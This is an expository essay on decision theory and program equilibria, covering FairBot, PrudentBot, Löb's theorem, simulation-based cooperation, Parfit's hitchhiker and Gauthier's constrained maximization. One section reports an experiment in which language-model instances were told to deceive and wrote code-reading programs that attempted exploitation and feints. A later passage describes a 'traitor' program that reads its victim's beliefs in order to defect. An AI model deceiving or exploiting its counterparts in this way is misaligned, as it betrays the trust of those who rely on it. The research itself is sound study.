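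Vladimir Slepnev's formal model suggests that the outcome can depend on the axioms the agent and the predictor use, as well as on their computing power. Each searches for mathematical proofs about the other. Suppose the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, while the agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. So the agent can quickly prove that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the agent takes one box, without learning his forecast. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

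If the agent uses Peano arithmetic and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's are trustworthy, so it has no general proof that the forecast will match its act. It takes both boxes, and the predictor proves that it will. A reader of this model wondered whether that might be the right choice for an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor. Even so, the model suggests that a solution would need the agent to find the link between its act and the forecast before it finds the forecast itself.

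### The dispute of 2009

Dai and Yudkowsky had already argued about whether intelligence could be a handicap. In an earlier essay, Dai had asked why humans aren't much smarter, given how much human intelligence varies. He suggested that part of the answer might be that smart players can lose to simpler ones.

In his example, a large population plays a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with random partners. Mutual cooperation earns 2 points each and mutual defection 0. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and the victim loses 10. The results of half the games, chosen seemingly at random, become public. Players cooperate with anyone of good reputation, and anyone caught defecting against such a player loses that reputation. This can keep everyone cooperating, because a player who defects gains 1 extra point now but has a 50% chance of being exposed and losing 2 points in every later round.

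Then some smart players work out which results will stay secret, and everyone knows who these players are. They defect in the secret games because they lose nothing by it. An ordinary player who keeps cooperating with a smart one averages −4 points, since she gets 2 in half the games and −10 in the other half. By defecting she would average 1.5. So in some versions of the game, the only stable outcome is for ordinary players to treat every smart player as a cheat from the start. Ordinary players still earn 2 points from one another, but smart players get 0 whenever they meet an ordinary one.

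Yudkowsky told Dai to retract the essay. He argued that ordinary players can't tell which games are secret, but they can work out that smart players will defect in those games if defecting is the smart choice. Smart players who understand this will cooperate in secret games too, and ordinary players will have no reason to shun them. Yudkowsky thought Dai had imagined smart players who followed CDT and so ignored the effects of being predictable.

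Dai answered that he was writing about evolution, which has produced plenty of players too simple to simulate a smart one. Such a player's action is logically independent of the smart player's decision, so the smart player should secretly defect against it. The simple player is then right to be suspicious, and it can learn this from experience without knowing any game theory. He added that a population of honest smart players would be unstable because a mutant that cheated in secret would do better than the rest.

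Yudkowsky replied that evolutionary stability has no bearing on TDT, because organisms don't simulate one another. He said that when Dai concluded that smart players should defect, he was running a small simulation of a smart player in his head, but he simulated the wrong kind of player. Someone who makes that mistake gains nothing by it, because TDT agents will work out that he isn't correctly computing what they do. His action therefore doesn't depend on the output of their computation, and they will treat him accordingly.

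By this point Dai and Yudkowsky agreed more than they seemed to. Both held that a strong player should cooperate in secret only if the weak player's action depends on what the strong player decides. Dai denied that the weak players in evolutionary history met this condition, and Yudkowsky offered no evidence that they did. Yudkowsky's claim was about weak players who could model everything about a strong player except which games were secret. Years later, the two disagreed over whether he had meant these to include humans facing an AI.

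### A game for three programs

On 19 August 2009, Dai proposed a game that he thought a TDT agent would clearly lose. A host has built two programs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. A contestant submits a third program, and the host's two programs read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either whom it faces. The payoffs are:

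| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| One defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the contestant submits a CDT program, which always defects. Each TDT program is equally likely to face the other TDT program or the defector. If it cooperates, so does the other TDT program, and it gets 5 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2.5. If it defects, so does the other TDT program, and it gets 1 whichever program it faces. Both TDT programs therefore cooperate. The defector gets 6 whenever the host picks it, whereas a third TDT program would have got 5, because all three would have cooperated. The contestant therefore does better to submit a defector, whether she herself follows CDT or TDT.

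The TDT programs should cooperate as long as the chance *d* of meeting a defector is below 80%, because cooperating is worth 5(1 − *d*) and defecting is worth 1. The result also depends on the programs not knowing whom they face. If they knew, they would defect against the defector, and it would get 1.

By the earlier criterion, the two TDT programs are like a rock from the contestant's point of view. They cooperate whether or not her program does, so an LDT agent should exploit them. It is puzzling that programs following a supposedly better theory end up being exploited this way.

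Yudkowsky first replied that the game is unfair in the sense discussed above. He had claimed that TDT does well when an agent's payoff depends only on its decisions, but here the TDT programs respond to how the submitted program reaches its decision. He also asked how the two TDT programs had come to exist if submitting a defector is always the sensible choice.

He then suggested that the TDT programs might defect against everyone if the contestant submits a CDT program. She would get 1 for submitting a defector and 5 for submitting a cooperator, so she would submit a cooperator. But carrying out the threat would reduce the TDT programs' average from 2.5 to 1, and the threat works only if the contestant takes it into account before she chooses. Dai replied that if the contestant played the game herself, she could rewrite herself as a CDT agent that the programs couldn't tell from an agent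 that had always used CDT, so they couldn't single her out for punishment.

Yudkowsky compared the submitted program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If nobody wrote the "D", the cardboard cannot respond to threats, and TDT agents might as well cooperate with each other despite it. But a contestant who submits cardboard because she expects TDT programs to tolerate it is reasoning about their response, as a TDT agent would. He doubted that she could do this and still have her program treated like cardboard that nobody wrote on. Another participant noted that if agents can disguise themselves as natural defectors, others have more reason to suspect that an apparent natural defector is in disguise, and may stop tolerating any of them.

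### Deciding logically first

Yudkowsky conceded that TDT was incomplete and that the real issue was which decision comes first. Order in time cannot settle this, because in Newcomb's problem the predictor makes its forecast before the agent chooses, yet the forecast depends on that choice.

Dai proposed that if A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B decides logically first. B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A must take B's decision as given. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window has decided first, and the other has to swerve. In "agent simulates predictor", the predictor is weaker than the agent, so it decides first and the agent responds to a prediction that is already fixed.

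*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't really know how UDT works, but has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor. He writes 9 because he expects the agent to predict this and write 1, which it does.

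This human gains from his ignorance, while a simple player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would not. Both act like a rock with a move written on it. The best reply to a rock marked "9" is to write 1, which benefits the human, but the best reply to a rock in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Yudkowsky's point that a weak player gains nothing by miscomputing a strong one therefore holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players know whom they face, but not for games where the best reply to a stubborn opponent is to yield.

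The stronger agent could refuse to yield by always writing 5, whatever it predicts the human will write. A human who can work this out will also write 5, and each gets $5, but one who can't will still write 9, and both get nothing. If everyone would write 9 against an agent that yields, yielding always earns the agent $1, so refusing earns more on average if more than a fifth of its opponents understand the policy. Yudkowsky favoured policies of this sort. He argued that an agent should respond to offers it wants others to make and ignore most threats, because responding to threats encourages people to make them.

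If deciding first is an advantage, both sides will want to do it, but only one can. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that no fixed order exists. He also held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. Dai answered that using less may not work for a TDT agent, because its opponents may reason the same way and also use less, or may be unable to verify that it has held back.

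Others pointed out that deciding second is sometimes better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate her opponent always wins, and a general would rather know the enemy's plan than reveal his own. An agent wants the *option* of deciding first, which includes being able to announce that it will wait and respond.

### Later answers

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) gives the best-developed answer. Its agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent uses what it learns.

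In "agent simulates predictor", the agent chooses its policy before it has had time to compute the forecast. The forecast then seems to depend on the policy, so the agent chooses to take one box and sticks to this once it can compute the forecast. The predictor has enough computing power to reproduce this brief early stage, so he sees the policy and fills the box. If he fills it whenever he thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent will instead choose a policy of taking one box with probability just above 95% and both boxes otherwise, which earns it nearly $1,000,050 on average.

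Demski himself calls the method a dirty trick. The agent must choose late enough for its beliefs to be sensible but early enough that it hasn't yet learned the forecast, and the theory doesn't identify the right moment. In a later comment on the post, Martín Soto argued that no general rule could identify it, because an agent can't tell which facts it should have ignored without thinking about them. Demski had already admitted that the outcome could change dramatically when two such agents play each other and choose their policies at different moments. Each agent would presumably like the other to take its policy as given, which again raises the problem of who decides first.

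In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky denied that an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant. He wrote that it can learn anything it likes, because it never accepted that it must do whatever looks best given what it has learned. The post's author agreed that the agent can learn freely, but added that it must still decide which of its later actions should depend on what it learns, because others may exploit that dependence. Yudkowsky's answer works well for transparent boxes, where the agent can easily consider what it would do if they were empty. Applying it to a forecast that the agent has computed requires probabilities for what the computation might have output instead, and nobody has a satisfactory way to assign them.

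*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead describes idealised agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. By predicting themselves, they can reason about others running similar algorithms, which lets them cooperate in ways that conventional agents can't. But as a reader noted, these agents update on what they learn, so the theory doesn't explain how an agent should treat a forecast it has already computed. There is still no generally accepted solution to "agent simulates predictor", nor a generally accepted rule for which of two agents decides logically first.

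## Programs that read each other's source code

A predictor usually studies an agent that can't study it in return. But two computer programs can each read the other's source code before either moves, so each can predict the other while also being predicted by it.

Game theorists study programs that read each other's source code in program games. Two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma by each submitting a program. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the people collect the points. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither person could earn more by switching programs while the other person's program stayed the same. The people don't need LDT to want a cooperative program. The code each person submits can affect the other program's output, so even a CDT agent has reason to consider that effect when choosing a program.

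### Exact copies

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz, who coined the term "program equilibrium", in 2004 (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). If both people submit it, each gets 3 points. If one of them submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

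An exact-copy program defects against any program that isn't identical to it, however that program behaves, so a difference of one character is enough to prevent cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what a program does. Oesterheld gave two more examples in a February 2026 podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One person might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other wrote the same rule the other way round.

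A designer could add a list of other approved programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Barasz and colleagues say a population of exact-copy programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Programs that compare text can also enforce unequal outcomes. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time with a particular program that always cooperates, and defects against everything else. If the second player submits that program, she averages 1.8 points and the first player averages 3.8. She can't do better by switching, because any other program would get her at most 1 point. Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she would get if the others punished her. Game theorists often regard this as good news, but Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings, since it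 means a great many bad outcomes are stable too.

A program would do better to respond to what its opponent does than to the exact text of the opponent's code. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its move, which works if only one of the programs does it. If both do, program A runs program B, which runs A, which runs B again, and neither ever outputs a move.

### FairBot

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs by coding them as numbers. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

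Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. This is hard to guess because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that about 100 computer science students and faculty were asked to predict the outcome. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

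The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that *if* it has a proof of some statement, then that statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A trustworthy system therefore can't prove such a conditional for a false statement, though one might expect it to. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

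Suppose two people write FairBot independently, so their programs have different code. Let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does. So if *A* is provable, *B* is true.
2. The first program works the same way. So if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
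3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" has a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, both are true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that" and ⊢ for "Peano arithmetic proves", the last two steps are:

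$$\vdash \Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad\vdash A\wedge B$$

Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ, and let it state "if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then Peano arithmetic can prove Ψ, and can also prove that Ψ is provable. It can therefore prove that both programs cooperate, so each program finds this proof and cooperates. This shows that if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

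The programs don't need to share any code. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they still cooperate when they search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms are strong enough to carry out the reasoning above.

Critch uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory. When two FairBots play each other, neither can print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate", because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Their moves depend on each other logically, as the twins' moves did, although the programs may share almost no code. Yet if they run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other, so a causal decision theorist might think that either program would do better to print "defect". She can reply to Critch, as she did about commitments in Newcomb's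 problem, that the benefit comes from the designer's earlier choice of code.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, such as CooperateBot, so it gets 3 points when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same 2014 paper, was built to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Here is what each program earns against the others with the standard payoffs.

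| Points for | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against an exact-copy program | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-copy program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second proof. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so to prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, it would not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

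Barasz and colleagues prove that the second test is necessary. Among programs of the kind they study, none can both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent will treat it. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so it can't tell them apart. A proof that the opponent will cooperate doesn't establish the opponent's sensitivity, which also depends on *q*, the chance that it would cooperate with a defector. PrudentBot uses the opponent's treatment of DefectBot as a stand-in for *q*.

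The stand-in can mislead. Another of their programs, JustBot, cooperates with anyone it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. But JustBot never checks how its opponent will treat JustBot. A program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot would get 5 points from JustBot. It would have to tell the two apart by their source code, since they make the same move as each other against any given opponent. A program that judges its opponents only by their behaviour must treat JustBot and FairBot the same way, so JustBot's response to it does depend on how it treats JustBot.

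Filan suggested a more direct test, in which a program first tries to prove that its opponent would cooperate even if the program itself defected, and defects if it finds a proof. Oesterheld found this more principled than PrudentBot's test but saw problems with it. Each program may have to prove that the other's search will fail, which is the same difficulty that makes PrudentBot use stronger axioms. The test also runs into the problem of counterpossibles, because it involves a move that may be logically impossible for the program to make.

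Oesterheld is also less sure than Barasz and colleagues that a program should exploit CooperateBot when a clever person may have submitted it. That person might have chosen at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. This case is much like that of the judges who watch how an agent treats rocks.

### One property at a time

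FairBot has to prove only one fact about its opponent, and PrudentBot only two. Neither needs information about its opponent's goals, how it would play other games or the steps it will go through before it moves. Even a million-line program can be easy to predict if every path through it ends in "cooperate". Simulation, by contrast, has to reproduce the opponent's whole run to find its move.

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it sometimes defects against a program that would have cooperated but never cooperates with one that defects. Critch and colleagues observe that FairBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, and defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. They also note that FairBot cooperates with other programs that reward verifiable cooperation, and they ask under what conditions a population containing FairBots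 would evolve until every member did so.

The search for a single fact can still fail against some opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow versions of FairBot, each of which needs stronger assumptions than the last to cooperate. Any program of the kind they study that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with versions far enough along the series.

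### Versions for limited computers

FairBot as described could not run on any computer. No procedure can determine, for every statement, whether a proof of it exists, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. Critch's version therefore checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that the opponent will cooperate.

The original version of Löb's theorem says nothing about the length of proofs, so Critch proved a new one. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate", and let □ with a subscript mean "there is a proof of at most this many characters". Then, for a suitable function *f*:

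$$\text{if}\ \ \vdash\forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\rightarrow p(k)\big),\ \ \text{then}\ \ \vdash\forall k>\hat k,\ p(k)$$

If the axioms prove that a short enough proof of the statement would make it true, then they prove the statement for every *k* above some threshold *k̂*. The allowance *f*(*k*) can be far smaller than *k*. With an efficient proof system, it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. So two FairBots cooperate if both their limits are above a threshold, even if their code and limits differ.

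Searching for a proof can be slow. If a program tries strings in alphabetical order, the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. Critch and colleagues reply that a program need not search alphabetically. If both programs try the proof of Critch's theorem first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But their designers must then have anticipated roughly what sort of opponent they would meet, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs may differ. In 2022 they still listed a working FairBot on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

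Barasz and colleagues had written that all their programs, including PrudentBot, have limited versions, and that their theorems hold for those versions with the right settings. Critch and colleagues weren't convinced that existing results in logic were enough to show this, and they listed the existence of a limited PrudentBot as another open problem.

The approach also works when cooperation is not certain. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 90%.

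Oesterheld went back to simulation and found a simple way to stop the regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation usually starts another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies that move, up to the real players, who both cooperate.

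A smaller ε means a longer chain of simulations, while a larger one gives more away to defectors:

| ε | Simulations in an average chain | Average points against DefectBot | DefectBot's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

If ε is above 1/2, DefectBot earns more than the 3 points it could have earned by cooperating. An opponent that defects only occasionally can gain by defecting once ε is above 1/3, so ε can be at most 1/3 with the standard payoffs. With the payoffs in Oesterheld's note, ε can be as high as 2/3.

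When Filan called the long chains wasteful, Oesterheld answered that a clever compiler might recognise the pattern and skip to the end. He described a harder problem with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts two simulations, each of which starts two more, so new simulations start faster than old ones stop. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. A program stops if the next number on the list is below ε. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to its simulations, so they all stop at the same number.

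Without a shared list, each player simulates a different history. If a third player, Alice, cheats now and then, one player's simulation may show her cheating while the other's shows everyone cooperating. Only one of them then punishes her, which may not be enough to deter her.

Oesterheld shows that FairBot also cooperates with his simulating program. That program either cooperates outright or does whatever FairBot does, so FairBot is in effect playing a copy of itself. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It has to accept a proof that its opponent would *probably* defect against DefectBot. With that change, the proof-based and simulating programs all cooperate with one another, and only the exact-copy program doesn't cooperate with the others.

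### Looking for the wrong proof

Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues prove that two of these programs, with large enough limits, defect against each other. This happens even though the program seems kinder than FairBot and never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that it has proved will defect. Löb's theorem applies to either move, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the proof about two FairBots gives a proof of this result.

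Being able to search longer proofs therefore hurts these programs when they play each other. If each can check only proofs of up to ten characters, neither finds a proof and both cooperate. But they would also cooperate with DefectBot, because even the proof that DefectBot always defects is longer than ten characters.

Critch and colleagues see a warning here for institutions, whose rules and records outsiders can sometimes inspect. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they let each other inspect their rules and records, each may find grounds to expect the other to defect, and both expectations will come true. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations that expect to become transparent should first adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will.

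A third rule is to cooperate on finding a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Two exact copies of a program with this rule cooperate, because both halves of the sentence state the same thing and the proof is trivial. Such a program also cooperates with FairBot. Although each of these programs is a few lines long and has its opponent's complete code, Critch and two colleagues could not determine what this one does against the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. They also could not determine what FairBot does against that program, though they conjecture that FairBot exploits it.

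### A program that passes for honest

All these programs have their opponent's exact code. Suppose instead that a program assigns probability *h* to facing PrudentBot and 1 − *h* to facing DefectBot, and that PrudentBot will cooperate if the program does. Cooperating is then worth 3*h* points and defecting 1, so the program should cooperate if *h* is above 1/3.

A toy model circulated on LessWrong adds a traitor, a program that reads the uncertain program's beliefs to work out whether it will cooperate. The traitor defects whenever the uncertain program will still cooperate, and gets 5 points where an honest program would have got 3. It does best when the uncertain program's beliefs leave out the possibility of traitors, because the calculation of *h* then doesn't include them.

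The traitor models its victim very well, but it isn't a partner, because it doesn't use the model to repay cooperation. A better model of the traitor would protect the victim. This model needn't be detailed either, but it has to capture the one difference between traitors and honest programs. If the victim can't tell them apart, honest programs suffer too. Once honest programs make up less than a third of the opponents that look alike, the victim should defect against all of them, and each honest program gets 1 point instead of 3. Honest programs therefore have much to gain from being legible.

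Signals that anyone can copy don't help. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament, in about 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained the words and defected anyway. In a later tournament that Filan entered, many programs looked for a string of text that stood for a promise to cooperate. He thought such tricks didn't quite make sense but were better than nothing for a program that couldn't do much analysis.

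### Language models as readers and authors

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well such models predict what a program will do. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to check the answers.

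Names and comments can give a strategy away, so they repeated the test with the comments and class names removed, and again with every name in the code replaced by gibberish. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
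| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, told to reason step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models were evidently following the logic of the code, though they did worse on strategies that act partly at random. The models date from 2025, so current ones could probably score much higher. Even so, 84% accuracy would be enough for a one-shot dilemma. If a reader cooperated exactly when it predicted that its opponent would, and was right 84% of the time about both cooperators and defectors, its opponent would do better to cooperate. This holds whenever the reader's move matches the opponent's more than 71% of the time.

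But the test was about how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, which is an easier question than the one a player needs to answer. A strategy that cooperates with everyone passes, and so does one that punishes every defection, although only the second is a partner. The scores also combine errors about cooperative strategies with errors about uncooperative ones, and the two kinds of error have different consequences.

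In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had instances of the model Kimi K2 write the programs. They told some instances to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Two instances each submitted a Python program that could read the opponent's code while running, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Each instance then saw the other's code and the results, and wrote a new program. The instances did this ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing.

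The instances played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 when her opponent takes one of hers. All three types generally did best against the cooperative type, though the other two exploited it only moderately. According to another language model used as a judge, the cooperative type mostly wrote defences against its opponent's last program, while the deceptive type made the most attempts at exploitation and was the only one to use feints often.

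The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round of submissions and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, turning into variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. This shift makes sense in a ten-round game, where a program can respond to its opponent's earlier moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-shot games, where a program has only its opponent's code to respond to.

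The researchers then calculated how a population would change if types that earn more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up entirely of either the cooperative type or the deceptive type was stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, instead of relying on exact proof or simulation.

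Oesterheld expects that players will rarely see an opponent's full source code, and may not want to reveal their own. He told Filan that less information might help, because it can leave fewer bad equilibria. In his work on similarity-based cooperation, programs are told only how similar they are to each other, and under some conditions only good equilibria result. A language model that plays from a known prompt is also a partly visible program. Its opponent can read the prompt, but may not have the model's billions of parameters, or may be unable to do much with them.

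## Two people face to face

People can judge each other by watching faces, listening to voices and weighing promises, though they can't inspect each other's source code. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker's life depends on how well a stranger makes this judgment.

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left behind at $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT would keep the money, because once she is in the city she has nothing more to gain by paying. She knows in the desert that she won't pay, so her promise is a lie, and the driver almost certainly leaves her there. An LDT agent would pay, so she is telling the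 truth when she promises to.

In Arbital's version, both people are selfish and the driver reads faces well. The hitchhiker answers the same question twice, once in the desert when she predicts what she will do in the city, and once in the city when she does it. Her face shows the first answer, and an LDT agent assumes that the second can't differ from it. Like FairBot, the driver needs to know only what she will do, so he doesn't have to understand how she reasons.

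Suppose he judges truths and lies correctly with the same probability *a*. A hitchhiker who would pay gets a lift with probability *a* and is then $999,000 better off than if he had left her. One who wouldn't pay gets a lift with probability 1 − *a* and is $1,000,000 better off. Being someone who pays is worth more when

$$999{,}000\,a > 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a)$$

which holds when *a* is above about 50.03%. The driver could therefore be almost as bad as a coin toss. At 99%, paying is worth $989,010 and not paying $10,000.

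People are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found an average accuracy of about 54%. If the driver is that accurate, a hitchhiker who would pay can expect $539,460, and one who wouldn't can expect $460,000. The hitchhiker should be willing to pay up to about $148,000 for the lift.

This assumes that the driver acts on what he sees, and a selfish driver with 54% accuracy usually has no reason to. Suppose half of all hitchhikers would pay the $1,000. If he judges a hitchhiker to be honest, the chance that she will pay is 54%, and if he judges her to be lying, it is 46%. He should take everybody if the trip costs him less than $460 and nobody if it costs more than $540. His choice depends on his reading of her face, and therefore on her decision, only when the cost is between those two figures. For a driver with 99% accuracy,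 the range is $10 to $990.

### Translucent people

David Gauthier, who proposed constrained maximization, built a theory of morality on people's ability to read each other. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

He compares two kinds of people. A conditional cooperator (his constrained maximizer) cooperates if she thinks the other person is one too, and otherwise defects. A defector always defects. The payoffs are 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let *r* be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and *q* the chance that a defector who meets a conditional cooperator exploits her.

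Anyone gets 1/3 from a meeting in which both defect. A conditional cooperator gets 1/3 more when she and another recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses her 1/3 when a defector exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A defector gets 2/3 more when he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*. So conditional cooperators do better when

$$\frac13+\frac{rp}{3}-\frac{(1-r)q}{3} > \frac13+\frac{2rq}{3}$$

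Multiplying by 3 and collecting the terms in *q* gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1+\frac1r$$

If half the population are conditional cooperators, *p* must be more than 3 times *q*. For example, if they recognise each other 60% of the time, defectors must fool them less than 20% of the time. If only one person in ten is a conditional cooperator, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*, so with the same 60% recognition rate, defectors must fool them less than about 5.5% of the time. Even if almost everybody is a conditional cooperator, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

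A poor reader can still pass this test more easily than the sensitivity threshold. With Gauthier's payoffs, an agent who must simply cooperate or defect should cooperate only if the other player's sensitivity is above 1/2. A conditional cooperator risks less because she can defect when she is unsure. With a *p* of 30% and a *q* of 5%, she does better than a defector in an evenly split population, although *p* and *q* differ by only 25 percentage points.

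*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds a case that Gauthier left out, in which one conditional cooperator trusts another who fails to recognise her and defects. If each recognises the other independently with probability *p*, each is as likely to exploit the other by accident as to be exploited. With these payoffs, the condition above therefore stays the same.

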